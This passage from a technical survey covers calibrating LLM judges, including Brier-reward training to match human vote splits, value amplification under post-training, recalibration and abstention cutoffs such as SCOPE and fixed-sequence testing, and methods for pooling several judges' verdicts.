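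If likelihood gaps rank items in the right order, they are good enough for choosing which items to send to a panel of people, and even a weak correlation is better than choosing at random. But a claim such as "about 70% of people would find this acceptable" requires human votes on at least a sample of similar items.

### Training a judge to report the split

The most direct way to get the size right is to train for it. A reward for picking the winner pushes the judge's probability towards 100%, as the section on preference training explained, so the reward has to change. Li and colleagues, in *Judging with Confidence*, have the judge write out a probability $p$ that answer B is better. They then compare it with one annotator's vote $y$, which is 1 for B and 0 for A, using a reward based on the Brier score:

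$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

If a share $q$ of the population prefers B, the average reward is

$$1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)\,p^2$$

The expected reward has slope $2(q - p)$ with respect to $p$, so it is highest when the judge's reported probability $p$ equals $q$, the share of voters who prefer that answer. With a 55/45 split, a judge that reports 55% gets an average reward of 0.75, and one that reports 99% gets 0.56. The split on each item doesn't have to be measured, because one vote per item is enough if there are many items and the voters are a fair sample of the population.

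The table compares the ordinary token probability, the same probability after temperature scaling, and the judge trained with this reward. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the judge's probability and the share of ten votes.

| Judge | Method | Typical error, in points | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Token probability | 34 | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Temperature scaling | 29 | 81% |
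| Gemma 2 9B | Trained with Brier reward | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Token probability | 42 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Temperature scaling | 34 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained with Brier reward | 30 | 86% |

Training improved both measures, but dividing every gap by one constant achieved most of the reduction in error, especially for Gemma. This helps people who already have gaps and can't retrain the judge. Even the trained judges were still off by 28 to 30 points. Estimating a split from only ten votes would cause a typical error of at most 16 points, so most of the remaining error comes from the judges. Training also made the judges much less sensitive to the order of the answers, raising the share of consistent verdicts from 80% to 89% for Gemma and from 65% to 90% for Qwen.

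Li and colleagues also found that, for the same labelling budget, training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each worked better than training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. They credit the greater variety of pairs, which is plausible, but the training methods also differed. They used reinforcement learning for the single votes and supervised fine-tuning for the sets of ten.

A bigger problem is that the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to play a random persona for each vote. The judges therefore learned to match one model's simulation of a varied population. The only test against people used 1,000 pairs with three human annotators each, and it measured agreement with the majority. The trained Gemma judge agreed 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This shows that the training didn't spoil the judge's verdicts on human data, but it doesn't show that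 the judge's probabilities match how people's votes split.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, used human votes on sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. When they trained 8-billion-parameter models only on majority labels, many of the models' stated probabilities were near 0 or 1. They then also trained the models to explain why people might disagree and to state a confidence that reflected the vote. For Llama 3.1 8B on sarcasm, the average gap between the stated probability and the human vote share fell from 31 points to 13, while accuracy stayed at about 85%. Some of that gain may come from practice at stating a confidence, which the models trained only on majority labels didn't have before the test.

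The skill transferred only partly to new tasks. On sarcasm, Qwen3 8B was off by 42 points without any training, 30 after training on sentiment votes, and 15 after training on sarcasm votes. So a judge trained on how people split over tone and taste may not accurately predict how they split over euthanasia.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to learn disagreement in another way, using all the annotators' labels and giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Suppose ten people all slightly prefer A on one pair, while on another pair six strongly prefer A and four strongly prefer B. The average difference in scores, which is all an ordinary margin measures, could be the same for both pairs, but the spread of scores would differ. Their models were better than standard reward models at distinguishing divided pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 in AUROC.

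### Whose views to match

Every method of this kind needs a population, and the choice of population can change the answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another prefer A to B. If the groups count equally, support for A is 45% and B wins. If the first group makes up 80% of the annotators, support for A is 54% and A wins, even though no one's preference has changed. A judge can be perfectly calibrated to either population, and calibration tests can't determine which population is right to use.

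In practice, the population is often whoever labelled the data. These people may be crowd workers, students or contractors in one country, while the judge's verdicts affect users elsewhere. For a question of taste, the intended users seem the natural choice. For a medical question, most people would want doctors to count for more, and for a moral question, it is controversial whether anyone's view should carry extra weight. A developer may also decide not to follow the split in opinion, for instance by refusing a request whenever a sizeable minority finds it dangerous. That can be a reasonable policy, but the judge's gap then reflects the policy and shouldn't be read as evidence that the public agrees with it.

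Reducing each group to its majority view can make groups look more opposed than they are. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans support a policy, the two majorities give opposite answers even though the groups' opinions are nearly the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that this was true of many of the American survey questions they used.

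### How post-training shapes value choices

Liu and colleagues compared pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, or university graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and chose questions on which the two groups' majority answers differed. They built training sets in which the share of examples giving one group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and trained three base models on each. They used supervised fine-tuning on all the models first, then trained some further with DPO, GRPO or both, in either order.

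Every training path amplified the imbalance on questions that the training had covered in different words. For example, if 70% of the training examples gave the Democratic answer, the model gave the Democratic answer on more than 70% of the questions where its answer matched either group's. For Llama 3.1 8B on party questions, the amplification averaged 12 percentage points. On questions the training didn't cover, the model still favored the more common group, but by 5 points less than the training data did.

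One would expect a model that gives only its most likely answer to amplify the majority view somewhat, but the pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities of the answers. Those probabilities had moved too far towards the majority, as the theory of preference training predicts.

The training paths that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least, even though Liu and colleagues ran it with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which in theory should allow the gap to grow without limit. They suggest that the training signal fades once a model gives the same answer nearly every time, because GRPO then has little left to compare. DPO's signal doesn't depend on sampled answers, and the paths that ended in DPO amplified the imbalance more. DPO also produced high confidence across the range of training mixtures, so a wide gap from a DPO-trained model doesn't show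 that people were united, or even that the training data leaned strongly to one side.

Letting the models reason before answering kept their choices close to the training mixture, though a model trained mostly on one group's opinions still favoured that group. This is compatible with Ni and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were worse at matching human splits, because the experiments measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted which group a model sided with over many questions, and a model can be balanced by that count while being nearly certain on each question.

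An existing leaning can also be hard to remove. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data restored balance in versions of Llama with different political leanings. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed data with a clear majority of opposing opinions. From some starting points, training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance with any data mixture. One can therefore infer little about a judge's values from its last training method without also knowing what the model had learned before.

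Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the larger models' answers to ordinary tasks, with no opinion questions, and the smaller models still took on the larger ones' value preferences. A judge can therefore have leanings even if nobody deliberately trained it on opinions, so anyone who uses one on contested questions should compare its answers with those of several groups on questions where the groups differ.

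## Correcting the gap and deciding when to abstain

Often the only decision is whether to keep a verdict or abstain, which means discarding it or passing it to a person or a better judge. Confidence is good enough for this if it tends to rank correct verdicts above wrong ones. Qwen2.5 14B's order-averaged confidence on MT-Bench had a poor ECE of 0.174 but a fairly good AUROC of 0.777. Badshah and colleagues used labelled pairs to choose a confidence cutoff that kept half of the model's verdicts. The error rate was just under 10% for those verdicts, compared with 23% for all of them. Someone who needs the confidence value itself, for instance to weigh the likely harm from an error against the effort of a human check, has to recalibrate it first.

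### Three ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all use labelled verdicts to fit a function from the size of the gap to the chance that the verdict is right. Temperature scaling fits one number, $T$, and Platt scaling fits two, $a$ and $b$:

$$P_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{|g|}{T}\right), \qquad P_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(a\,|g| + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling therefore can't change the ranking of verdicts between two answers, and neither can Platt scaling if $a$ is positive.

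With more than two options, temperature can change how items rank by confidence. Suppose a judge assigns 90% to its top answer on one item and 10% to the only alternative. On another item, it assigns 91% to its top answer and 1% to each of nine alternatives. A temperature of 2 lowers the 90% to 75% and the 91% to 51%. The second drop is larger because all nine small probabilities grow.

Temperature scaling also can't lower a two-way verdict's confidence below 50%, even if verdicts with that gap are usually wrong. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the gap by $a$ and then adds an offset $b$, which can be negative. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the decision model Laya had a median confidence of 99.9% on questions with at least 11 options, which is a log-odds of 6.9 nats. The Platt fit for those questions had $a = 0.25$ and $b = -0.45$, so it reduces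 6.9 nats to $0.25 \times 6.9 - 0.45 = 1.28$ nats, or 78% confidence.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the gap widens. It sorts the labelled verdicts by gap and merges neighbours wherever accuracy falls. If five equal groups have accuracies of 60%, 70%, 65%, 80% and 95%, it merges the second and third into one step at 67.5%. It can fit a curve of almost any shape, but also noise. If the five labelled verdicts with the widest gaps all happen to be right, it will give every later verdict in that range a 100% probability of being right.

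The best method depends mostly on the number of labels. Isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most on maths questions in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026). *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recalibrated the combined scores of several judges and found that isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, and that Platt scaling was the most robust default. The two methods differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 in ECE in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which used large training sets, and temperature scaling was generally ineffective there. As a rough guide, temperature scaling suits a few dozen labels and Platt scaling a few hundred, while isotonic regression is worth trying with a thousand or more.

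### Labels from the right task

Using labels from the task at hand matters even more. Afrin and Shihab asked eight small open judge models how likely an answer was to be correct, on eight tasks ranging from school maths to summaries. They fitted each recalibration method on one task and applied it to another, then also tried fitting it on 16 labels from the new task. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which recalibration increased the average squared error of the probabilities.

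| Method | Source of the labels | ECE | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature | One other task | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt | One other task | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other task | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature | All seven other tasks | 0.271 | 17% |
| Temperature | New task, 16 labels | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt | New task, 16 labels | 0.257 | 12% |

Using 16 labels from the target task worked better than using anything from other tasks. These judges stated their confidence as a number, and each task had only 40 items, so the exact figures may not carry over to token gaps. But the result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one frontier judge tested. Platt scaling made its probabilities worse on average when fitted on another task, but never when fitted on 16 labels from the new task.

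A correction may not transfer between two tasks even if the judge is about equally accurate on both. Suppose a judge assigns a 25% probability of being correct to half the answers and 75% to the rest. On one task those figures are exactly right, and on another they are reversed, so answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time and vice versa. Half the answers are correct on each task, but the probabilities are perfect on the first and off by 50 points on the second. In the experiments, the difference in accuracy between tasks had a correlation of only 0.25 with the harm from Platt scaling, with a confidence interval that included zero. With answers from a different model, the correlation fell to 0.09. Measuring accuracy on the new task requires labels anyway, and those labels are better used for recalibration.

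Recalibration can also lead to worse decisions. Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 50% and penalized abstaining half as much as an error. After Platt scaling with labels from other tasks, many scores fell below 50%, so the share of accepted answers dropped from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73. Anyone who recalibrates a gap should therefore choose the cutoff again. If the cutoff comes from labelled data anyway, a strictly increasing correction doesn't change which verdicts the user can keep.

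### Taking 90% at face value

The simplest way to aim for at most 10% errors is to accept every verdict to which the judge assigns a probability of at least 90%. Badshah and colleagues compared this method with SCOPE, which uses labelled pairs to choose the cutoff. These are their results on MT-Bench, averaged over 1,000 random splits of 2,000 pairs, with half the pairs used to choose the cutoff and half to test it.

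| Judge | Kept at 90% or more | Errors among them | Kept by SCOPE | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 25.1% | 25% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95% | 23.1% | 50% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 20.0% | 50% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 18.4% | 54% | 9.8% |

Filtering verdicts by the probabilities at face value let through about twice as many errors as intended, or more. It removed few verdicts because these judges gave almost every verdict a probability above 90%. Only one of the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, Llama 3.1 70B on RewardBench, met the error limit this way, with 9.4% errors.

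### SCOPE's threshold rule

SCOPE starts from the order-averaged score and looks for the loosest cutoff that passes a test on the labelled pairs. Let $\alpha$ be the error limit. Each accepted verdict that is wrong adds $1 - \alpha$ to a running total, and each one that is right subtracts $\alpha$. The cutoff passes if

$$\sum_{\text{accepted}} (\text{error} - \alpha) \le -1$$

where "error" is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. With a 10% limit, a wrong verdict costs 0.9 and a right one earns 0.1. If a cutoff accepts 50 labelled verdicts and 4 are wrong, the total is $4 \times 0.9 - 46 \times 0.1 = -1.0$, so it passes. With 5 wrong, the total is $4.5 - 4.5 = 0$ and it fails, even though the error rate is exactly 10%.

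The rule is easier to remember in another form. Rearranging it gives

$$\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{\text{accepted}} \le \alpha$$

so the user adds one imaginary error before comparing the error rate with the limit. It follows that a 10% limit needs at least 10 accepted verdicts with no errors, and a 5% limit needs at least 20. A loose cutoff can pass after a stricter one has failed. If the next 10 verdicts after the failing 50 are all right, there are 5 errors in 60 and the total is back to −1.0.

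Coverage, the share of verdicts kept, depended heavily on the benchmark and the limit. With a 10% limit, SCOPE kept 59% to 98% of verdicts on RewardBench and 43% to 58% on Chatbot Arena. On JudgeBench, it kept 2% for Qwen2.5 7B and 11% for the 14B model. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from 7% with a 5% limit to 54% with a 10% limit and 95% with a 20% limit.

Badshah and colleagues also tried choosing the cutoff without the imaginary error. For Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench, this kept only 10% of verdicts, with an error rate of 11.6%. SCOPE's stricter test kept more than twice as many, presumably because it used the probabilities from both orders of the answers, while the simpler method used only one. Most of the gain in coverage therefore probably came from a better score.

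SCOPE's guarantee doesn't hold for every judge, although it is meant to. Suppose a judge is wrong 25% of the time and its gaps carry no information. About 6% of the time, the 10 labelled verdicts with the widest gaps will all be right by luck, so a cutoff just below those gaps will pass. The new verdicts it accepts will still be wrong 25% of the time. The proof wrongly treats the labelled pairs and the new pair as interchangeable even after the cutoff has been chosen using only the labelled pairs.

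The standard guarantee requires that moving the cutoff in one direction never increases the loss. Abstention breaks this condition because a stricter cutoff can raise or lower the total loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible with an extra allowance for how much the chosen cutoff shifts when one labelled item is removed. The allowance is small when confidence ranks items well. It was 0.006 for an image classifier with 1,000 labelled images and a target of 90% accuracy. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the possible excess over the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of cutoffs tried and shrinks as labels are added. SCOPE is therefore reasonable for a judge with a decent AUROC and several hundred labels, but unsafe for one whose gaps may be uninformative.

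### Fixed-sequence testing

Even if a guarantee about the expected error rate is correct, an unlucky labelled set can produce a higher error rate, because the guarantee averages over all the sets the user might have drawn. On JudgeBench, Qwen2.5 7B's error rate among accepted verdicts averaged 5.2% over the random splits, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so some splits must have gone well over 10%.

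Jung and colleagues offer a stronger promise. The user chooses a second number, $\delta$, and the error rate stays within the limit for at least a share $1 - \delta$ of the labelled sets. They start with a very strict cutoff, such as a confidence of 0.999, and count the errors among the labelled verdicts above it. They then compute the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. If a cutoff accepts $n$ labelled verdicts and $k$ are wrong, this upper bound is the rate $R$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability $\delta$:

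$$P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k\bigr) = \delta$$

If the bound is within the limit, the procedure loosens the cutoff and repeats. The first time the bound exceeds the limit, the procedure stops and keeps the last cutoff that passed.

This test gives more protection than SCOPE's but is stricter. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, a cutoff that accepts 50 labelled verdicts can have only 1 error, whereas SCOPE allows 4. With 500 accepted, it can have about 40 and SCOPE allows 49, so the difference is proportionally much smaller when labels are plentiful. The first cutoff also needs at least 22 labelled verdicts above it. With only 10, the bound is 21% even if all 10 are right, so the search stops without accepting any cutoff.

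Testing many cutoffs normally raises the risk that a bad one passes by luck. Fixing the order in advance avoids this. The search can select a bad cutoff only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

On TL;DR, Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled pairs of summaries and aimed for 90% agreement with the human majority. Mistral 7B judged each pair first, and doubtful pairs went to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then, if still doubtful, to GPT-4 Turbo. The procedure kept 56% of pairs and reached the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. When they used GPT-4 Turbo alone and picked the loosest cutoff with an observed error rate below 10%, they kept 58% of pairs and reached the target in 48% of runs. This is expected, because a cutoff chosen to sit right at the limit will miss the target about half the time. The higher success rate seems worth the two-point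 loss in coverage.

They also tested a realistic change of data by labelling answers from some chatbots and applying the cutoff to answers from others. The target still held in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. This is reassuring about new chatbots, but it isn't evidence about new kinds of question, because the conversations all came from Chatbot Arena.

### Finding a better ranking

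Both procedures accept any confidence score, but they can keep more verdicts when the score ranks verdicts better. Jung and colleagues' simulated annotators, described in the section on human labels, improved calibration more than ranking. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on AlpacaEval, ECE fell from 0.293 to 0.058, while AUROC rose only from 0.581 to 0.632. Most of the extra prompts also don't seem worth their cost for abstention. On Chatbot Arena, using five simulated annotators instead of one raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the API cost.

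Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, train a small neural network to produce the ranking. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities for the same pair under many different sets of example choices. Training compares a verdict that matched the human label with one that didn't, and penalizes the network unless it gives the matching verdict higher confidence by some margin. The training procedure also adjusts this margin. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5 72B. HH-RLHF consists of conversations that people labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness.

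| Dataset | Token probability | Simulated annotators | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TL;DR | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Unlike temperature scaling, this method can improve the ranking, because it uses more information than the gap alone. But it requires a lot of data and computation. It needs about 3,000 training examples per dataset and 155 prompts per pair, because each of the five simulated annotators has five examples and every non-empty subset of those five is a separate prompt.

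The fixed order of the tests is enough to make Jung and colleagues' guarantee valid. Jin and colleagues argue that the guarantee depends on accuracy rising steadily with confidence, which often fails in practice, but a dip in accuracy among the most confident verdicts just stops the search early and reduces coverage. In Jin and colleagues' own results, with a target of 85% agreement and $\delta$ at 10%, the learned ranking reached the target in 95% of runs on AlpacaEval and 93% on Chatbot Arena, but in only 79% on TL;DR and 52% on HH-RLHF. A valid test on randomly split data shouldn't fall that far below 90%, so the procedure probably departed from the theory. These shortfalls are a good reason to check the error rate of accepted verdicts on held-out labelled pairs, even when a theorem covers the method.

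For reasoning judges, whose verdict tokens usually have probabilities near 100%, the judge's internal state may be a better source of confidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations in a middle layer at the last token, to predict whether the verdict is right. They use the Brier score as the training loss, which rewards calibration directly. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes predicted which answer was better.

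The probes were well calibrated on new pairs from the human-preference dataset they were trained on, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.09 across six judges, compared with 0.12 to 0.20 for the judges' stated confidence. On JudgeBench, which was new to the probes, their ECE was 0.05 to 0.14, compared with 0.11 to 0.26 for stated confidence. On RewardBench, also new, the probes did worse than stated confidence, at 0.07 to 0.19 compared with 0.01 to 0.08. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and suggest that this may suit risky applications. A simpler description is that the probes were trained on harder pairs and were therefore underconfident on easy ones, which is the same transfer problem that Afrin and Shihab found.

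The gain in ranking was smaller. On JudgeBench, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for token probability and 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence. A probe is worth trying for users with an open model and thousands of labelled pairs. Other users can get most of the benefit by asking the judge for a probability.

### An average can hide a bad group

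The guarantees cover the average error over all accepted verdicts, on items like the labelled ones, but not the error on each kind of question. Suppose a cutoff accepts 800 chat verdicts with 4% errors and 200 reasoning verdicts with 34% errors. The overall error rate is 10% (32 + 68 errors in 1,000 verdicts), but about a third of the accepted verdicts are wrong for anyone who uses the judge only for reasoning.

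In practice, confidence can be much more informative on some tasks than on others. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The answers with the narrowest margins were sent to a larger model from the same family, and the study measured how well a narrow margin identified the errors that the larger model would correct. The AUROC averaged 0.705 for sorting texts by topic, 0.612 for reading comprehension and 0.510, barely better than chance, for knowledge and reasoning. Among the fifth of reasoning answers with the widest margins, 63% to 86% were wrong. This is an extreme case, because the larger models also got at most 29% of these questions right. But a single cutoff for all three tasks would have kept many of the small models' wrong answers on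 reasoning questions.

When the researchers sent half of all answers to the larger model, the share sent also differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. The table averages over the nine combinations of task and model family.

| Language | Sent to the larger model | Accuracy, one ranking for all | Accuracy, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
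| Hindi | 51% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

Hossen and colleagues conclude that English is the most clearly disadvantaged language, because the small models were more confident in English and so sent fewer English answers to the larger model. This holds relative to equal shares, although Bangla was the least favoured language in three of the nine combinations and Urdu in one. But the remaining errors are still mostly in the other languages. After routing, 52% of the Urdu answers were wrong, compared with 39% of the English ones. Giving each language an equal share of the larger model's time barely changed this gap.

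A separate abstention cutoff should be chosen for each kind of question that matters, using labels of that kind, though this takes more labels. If a judge is wrong on 5% of the verdicts above a cutoff, SCOPE's rule with a 10% limit needs about 20 accepted verdicts in every group, and fixed-sequence testing needs considerably more. The error report should at least list separately any group too small for its own cutoff. For probabilities, Angelopoulos offers a partial alternative that uses regression to fit one adjustment per group, even when groups overlap. He used it on predictions of reoffending to correct the average for each race and sex at once. This method makes each group's average probability about right, but it doesn't limit the errors among the accepted verdicts in any group.

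### Contested items need their own labels

Even a separate cutoff may not work for contested items, because a majority label from a few annotators is unstable. If opinion is split 55/45 and three annotators label each item, a judge that always picks the more popular answer still has a measured error rate of 43%. No cutoff can bring that rate below 10%, except by luck on a small sample.

Calibration data often leave out ties. Badshah and colleagues removed them before drawing their 2,000 pairs, as Jung and colleagues did for AlpacaEval and TL;DR. Real use includes ties, so the new pairs aren't exchangeable with the labelled ones and the calibration guarantee doesn't apply to them. On Auto-J, a benchmark that keeps ties as a possible label, GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people only 63% of the time.

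A cutoff removes some contested items on its own. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for pairs from Chatbot Arena. On average, the majority answer got 90% of the votes where their judges gave a verdict and 82% where they abstained. Length and shared wording didn't explain the difference. Three people choosing at random would produce an average majority of 75%, so the pairs the judges declined were quite contested on the whole, but some contested pairs probably remained among the rest.

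The labelled sample should therefore include contested items and ties in the proportion expected in use, with several human votes on each item. Five votes can identify a badly divided item, but measuring the split accurately takes many more. For items with a clear majority, the report can give coverage and the error rate among accepted verdicts. For contested items, it should give the share on which the judge issued a verdict and the average distance between the judge's probability and the human split. If the judge issues confident verdicts on many contested items, people should decide those items instead, even if the judge's error rate on the rest is low.

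## Combining judges when one is confident and wrong

A user can ask several judges about a doubtful pair and pool their answers, instead of passing the pair to one better judge. This helps when the judges make different mistakes, since the others can outweigh whichever judge is wrong. If the wrong judge is the most confident, the result depends on how the user pools the answers.

### Votes, averages and sums

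Suppose answer A is right. Two judges give it a probability of 85%, and a third gives it 0.2%. A majority vote counts only which answer each judge favours. Averaging takes the mean of the three probabilities. Adding log-odds means summing the three likelihood gaps and converting the total back into a probability.

| | Probability of A | Gap in favour of A, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 85% | 1.73 |
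| Second judge | 85% | 1.73 |
| Third judge | 0.2% | −6.21 |
| Average of the probabilities | 57% | |
| Sum of the gaps | 6% | −2.74 |

The vote picks A by two to one and the average picks A narrowly, but the sum picks B with 94% confidence.

The rules differ in how much influence they give a single judge. In an average of three probabilities, one judge can move the result by at most a third, so it can't overrule two others that both give A more than 75%. A sum of log-odds has no such limit, so a judge that gave A one chance in a million would overrule seven judges that each gave it 85%.

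We can still add the gaps, but shrink the third judge's gap first. Dividing it by 5 leaves −1.24 nats, which brings the total to 2.23 nats, or 90% for A. This assumes that the third judge is right only 78% of the time when it gives a verdict 99.8% probability. That correction is not especially harsh, since one judge in the section on human labels was right 61% of the time when its token probabilities averaged 98%.

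But the sum would be correct if the third judge really were right 998 times in 1,000 at that gap and the three judges erred independently. The majority's answer would then have a 6% chance of being right given the judges' reports, and following the vote would usually be a mistake. The first two judges contribute 3.47 nats between them, as much as one judge that is right 97% of the time. So the third judge should overrule them only if it is right more than 97% of the time when its gap is this wide. Checking this requires labelled data, because the gap alone doesn't show how often the judge is right.

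Adding log-odds also assumes that one answer is right and that each judge supplies separate evidence about which one it is. If the goal is to predict how human opinion splits, the judges are all estimating the same share, so averaging makes more sense. If three judges each predict 60% support for A, the combined estimate should be about 60%, but adding their log-odds gives 77%.

### The weight a judge has earned

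For judges that only vote, we can work out how much each vote should count. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Judge $j$ is right with probability $q_j$, whichever answer is right, and once we know the right answer, one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. If judge $j$ votes for A, the chance of that vote was $q_j$ if A is right and $1 - q_j$ if B is right. By Bayes' rule, the vote multiplies the odds on A by $q_j/(1-q_j)$. Taking logarithms turns the product over all the judges into a sum:

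$$\log \frac{P(A \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_j v_j \log \frac{q_j}{1-q_j}$$

where $v_j$ is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B. The best weight for an independent judge is therefore $\log(q/(1-q))$.

A judge that is right 75% of the time should get a weight of 1.10. One that is right 90% of the time should get 2.20, so it counts as much as two of the 75% judges. A judge that is right 50% of the time should get a weight of 0, and one that is right 30% of the time should get −0.85, so its vote for A counts as evidence for B.

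Adding raw gaps in effect weights each judge by its own confidence. A judge that is 99% confident adds a log-odds gap of 4.60 to the total. If it is right only 75% of the time, that is more than four times the weight its accuracy justifies, and it can overrule four other judges that are just as accurate.

Accuracy has to be estimated from labelled pairs, and a short record can make a judge look perfect. *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, the study of recalibrated panels from the previous section, handles this by adding one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one:

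$$w = \log \frac{\text{right} + 1}{\text{wrong} + 1}$$

A judge that gets all 20 verdicts right then has a weight of 3.04 instead of an infinite one. By this formula, the third judge in the example would need about 500 labelled verdicts, all correct, to justify its 6.2 nats.

### The case for using confidence

A fixed weight gives all of a judge's verdicts the same influence, though the judge may be much more reliable on some pairs than others. Suppose three independent judges have perfectly calibrated gaps. Each judge's confidence in its verdict is 55% on a random half of the pairs and 95% on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%.

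All three judges have the same accuracy, so fixed weights amount to a majority vote, which is right 84% of the time. But verdicts with 55% confidence should get a weight of only 0.20, and those with 95% confidence should get 2.94. Adding the gaps applies these weights automatically and raises accuracy to 91%.

Averaging the probabilities picks the same winners in this example, so it is just as accurate, but the averages are too close to 50%. When all three judges give the same answer a probability of 95%, the average is also 95%, even though that answer is right more than 99.9% of the time if the judges are independent.

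The advantage of weighting judges' verdicts by their likelihood gaps depends on whether the gaps are calibrated and the judges' errors are independent. Recalibration can help with the first condition, but if a judge's gaps have an AUROC near 0.5, weighting its verdicts by them adds noise, and a fixed weight is better.

### Tests of confidence-weighted voting

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for pooling verdicts on JudgeBench's 350 pairs. Their judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and each gave a verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100. Majority voting was right on 80.0% of pairs. Weighting each vote by confidence or by its square root gave the same accuracy. A version that also used the entropy of the confidence reached 81.7%, only six more pairs.

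This is probably because the judges' weights were barely related to their reliability. The worst judge, Mistral NeMo, was right on 20% of pairs and had an ECE of 74 points, so its average confidence was around 94% if it was overconfident throughout. The two best judges, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right on about 77% of pairs, and the same calculation puts their average confidence at around 89%. Confidence weighting therefore probably gave the worst judge slightly more influence than either of the best two.

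Tian and colleagues did better by having another model read the judges' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations and then decide. The result depended heavily on which model did this. Accuracy was 86.3% with Qwen3 235B but 49.7% with GPT-4o, far below that of a simple vote. A much simpler method, asking DeepSeek-R1 about each pair ten times and taking the majority verdict, was right on 85.4% of pairs, only three pairs fewer than the best multi-judge result.

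These weights were stated confidences, and the results may not carry over to likelihood gaps. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on eight classification tasks. Within a task, the average correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probability it gave its answer was only 0.135. A vote weighted by gaps could therefore do better or worse than one weighted by stated confidence on the same pairs.

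### Weights based on past performance

Cooke's method, which decision theorists developed for panels of human experts, doesn't take confidence on trust. Each expert first answers seed questions whose answers are known, and its score on them determines its weight. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted this to language models. They score a model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer:

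$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_i(\text{right answer}_j), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The pooled forecast is a weighted average of the models' probabilities. Each subject has its own weights, so a model can have a large weight in biology and a small one in law.

Since $e^{s_i}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the right answers, a confident mistake lowers it sharply. Suppose two judges are each right on nine of ten two-way questions. One always gives its choice 90%, and the other always gives it 99.9%. Their geometric means are 0.72 and 0.50, so the cautious judge gets 59% of the weight and the overconfident one 41%. A calibrated judge that was right on only seven of ten would score 0.54 and also outrank the overconfident one. That weight seems too low for a judge with 90% accuracy. Shrinking its gaps before computing the weights would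 correct the overconfidence, so its weight would reflect how often it is right.

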